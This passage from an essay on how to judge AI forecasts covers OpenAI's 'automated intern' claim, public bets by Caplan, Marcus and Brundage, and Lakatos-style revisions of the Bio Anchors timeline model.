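On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

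Whether the agents count as automated interns depends on how much help "under human direction" allows. Human interns need help too, and a supervisor who helps one halfway through a task may still be pleased with the result. But someone who hears "automated" may expect the system to finish alone. These two people could disagree on whether OpenAI met its goal even if they agreed on every measurement.

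OpenAI had fixed the date nearly a year ahead, so it can't be accused of moving the deadline. But it chose the measurements, ran them and announced the verdict itself. Its verdict is weaker evidence than an outside group's scoring of tasks chosen in advance, with a limit on how often people could step in. OpenAI can still arrange such a test for the 2028 goal. Because this is a goal, the company can also direct its work towards whatever it measures, so outsiders have more reason to want a say in what is measured.

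### What sceptics said AI would not do

Sceptics face the same difficulty. When AI seems to have done something they predicted it wouldn't, they have to decide whether it really has.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet about AI that left him little room to reinterpret the result. In January 2023, ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterm exams. He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his midterms by early 2029. In March, OpenAI's GPT-4 got an A on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, and Caplan lost the bet years before the deadline. He had written the exams for his students and used his normal grading scale, so he could not easily dispute what an A meant. He also judged the bet himself, and gave GPT-4 the A even though it counted against him.

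Recording only that he lost understates how wrong he was. Suppose he had given AI a 50% chance over the six years, with the same risk each month. Losing would have a surprisal of 1 bit, but losing within the first two months would have a chance of only about 2%, or a surprisal of nearly 6 bits. The early result was one A rather than five, but it still suggests that he was wrong about the pace as well as the result.

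In 2022, Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, including understanding a film well enough to explain what is going on, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. He deserves credit for naming tasks and a year, but "reliably" and "bug-free" will be hard to judge. Programs of that length usually contain bugs whoever writes them, so on a strict reading most professional programmers would fail too. If an AI makes one mistake every 10,000 lines on average, it has about a 37% chance of writing a program of that length without any. Marcus could say that this isn't reliable, while an opponent could say that it's better than nearly every programmer she has worked with.

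He has another open bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Three of the tasks are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Even if AI does the other seven, Brundage needs one of these three to win. The bet may therefore depend on a judgment of artistic or scientific quality, and each man could find critics to support him.

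Others on the list are easier to judge, such as writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave this an 85% chance of happening by the end of 2027. They expect very fast progress, so Marcus's supporters have specific figures to disagree with.

Ren and Khoja also challenged a prediction by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil. According to Ren and Khoja, the pair predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events for at least a decade. Ren and Khoja gave a 60% chance that it would do so by the end of November 2026.

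A critic's summary can change a prediction as much as the forecaster's later explanations can. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with trained people, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. Ren and Khoja's version compares AI with people working without AI, and an AI would meet their standard by beating individual superforecasters. An AI could therefore meet Ren and Khoja's standard and still do worse than the teams that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasized.

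The results so far fit both positions. If superforecasters are better than most trained forecasters, the models that matched them on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark may already satisfy Ren and Khoja's main condition. But matching the best individuals isn't the same as beating a well-equipped team, and the benchmark covers more than geopolitics. Settling the original prediction would require a contest between AI and such teams on elections and similar events.

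### When it is right to change the test

Forecasters on both sides can fairly answer complaints about moving goalposts by saying that they chose a test because they thought only a system with some broader ability could pass it, and that they may have been wrong. If a program passes by a route nobody had considered, it would be foolish to insist that it has the broader ability just because someone once said that passing would prove it. Greenblatt makes this kind of objection to counting lines of code.

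The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell useful revisions from excuses. He argued that scientists may revise a theory to protect it from a failed prediction, as long as the revision leads to new predictions and some of those turn out to be right. If every revision only explains what has already gone wrong, the theory is degenerating.

Astronomy provides examples of both a correct revision and an incorrect one. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated the planet's position, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of it in 1846. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another planet, Vulcan, which didn't exist. Both revisions were legitimate, because in both cases astronomers knew where to look for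 the planet.

Amodei's defence of his code forecast doesn't yet meet this standard. If Anthropic is simply ahead of other companies, then ordinary software firms should reach 90% later, and he could say when. If the share of lines is too weak a measure, he could name a better one and predict its value. Greenblatt rejected the same measure, but he forecast how much AI would speed up engineers by the end of 2026, and that forecast could be proved wrong.

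Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, known as Bio Anchors, was one of the slower forecasts, with a median date for AGI in the 2050s. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast AI companies' effective computing power was growing. Effective computing power includes gains from better algorithms, which need fewer calculations to get the same result. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the model was mostly sound and that most of its error came from one number. Cotra's estimate implied that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but a later estimate put the figure at 200%.

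Effective computing power grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra and a later version of the model by Tom Davidson had assumed. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computing power available in 2020, and growth stays constant:

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

At 3.6-fold growth this takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold growth about 12. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13 years. The full models show a similar change. Davidson's model had a median of 2043, but it gave 2030 when John Crox put in the newer figures in 2025.

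There are good reasons to accept this correction, although it could be a numerical version of the "almost happened" defence. Someone can usually get a fashionable date from a model with several adjustable numbers by changing the right one afterwards, and Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 matches current opinion. But Cotra wrote in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her figure came mostly from a study of an easy image-recognition task, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on harder tasks. The new figure came from measurements of AI development, so nobody had to choose it to get 2030.

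The corrected model also makes predictions that could fail. If effective computing power keeps growing about tenfold a year and AGI is still far away in the mid-2030s, then the estimate of how much of it AGI needs was probably wrong too, and the model's defenders will have lost their best excuse. The revision doesn't improve the score of the original forecast, which gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the current median date. If AGI arrives by then, the original forecast will have a surprisal of more than 3.3 bits.

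Astral Codex Ten is more lenient with some of Cotra's critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come sooner than she thought, either because current methods would work quickly or because researchers would find new ones. He expected a new approach to make her calculations irrelevant. None has appeared, but the essay still counts his reasoning as basically right. He was right that her dates were too late. But when a forecaster says an outcome could happen in either of two ways, readers need a probability for each to tell how much the forecaster should learn if the less expected one happens.

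Forecasters can avoid some of these disputes by writing down exceptions in advance. Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that AI hallucinations, false statements that models present as facts, would be a nearly solved problem by the end of 2028. They will count it as a success if models reliably use citations from the internet, even if a model without internet access still invents things. They won't count errors that appear only when an expert designs a prompt to cause them, or errors copied from a source that was widely trusted at the time. Each exception makes it easier for them to be right, and a sceptic may think the exceptions far too generous. But she can object and offer them a bet on a stricter version before anyone knows the outcome.
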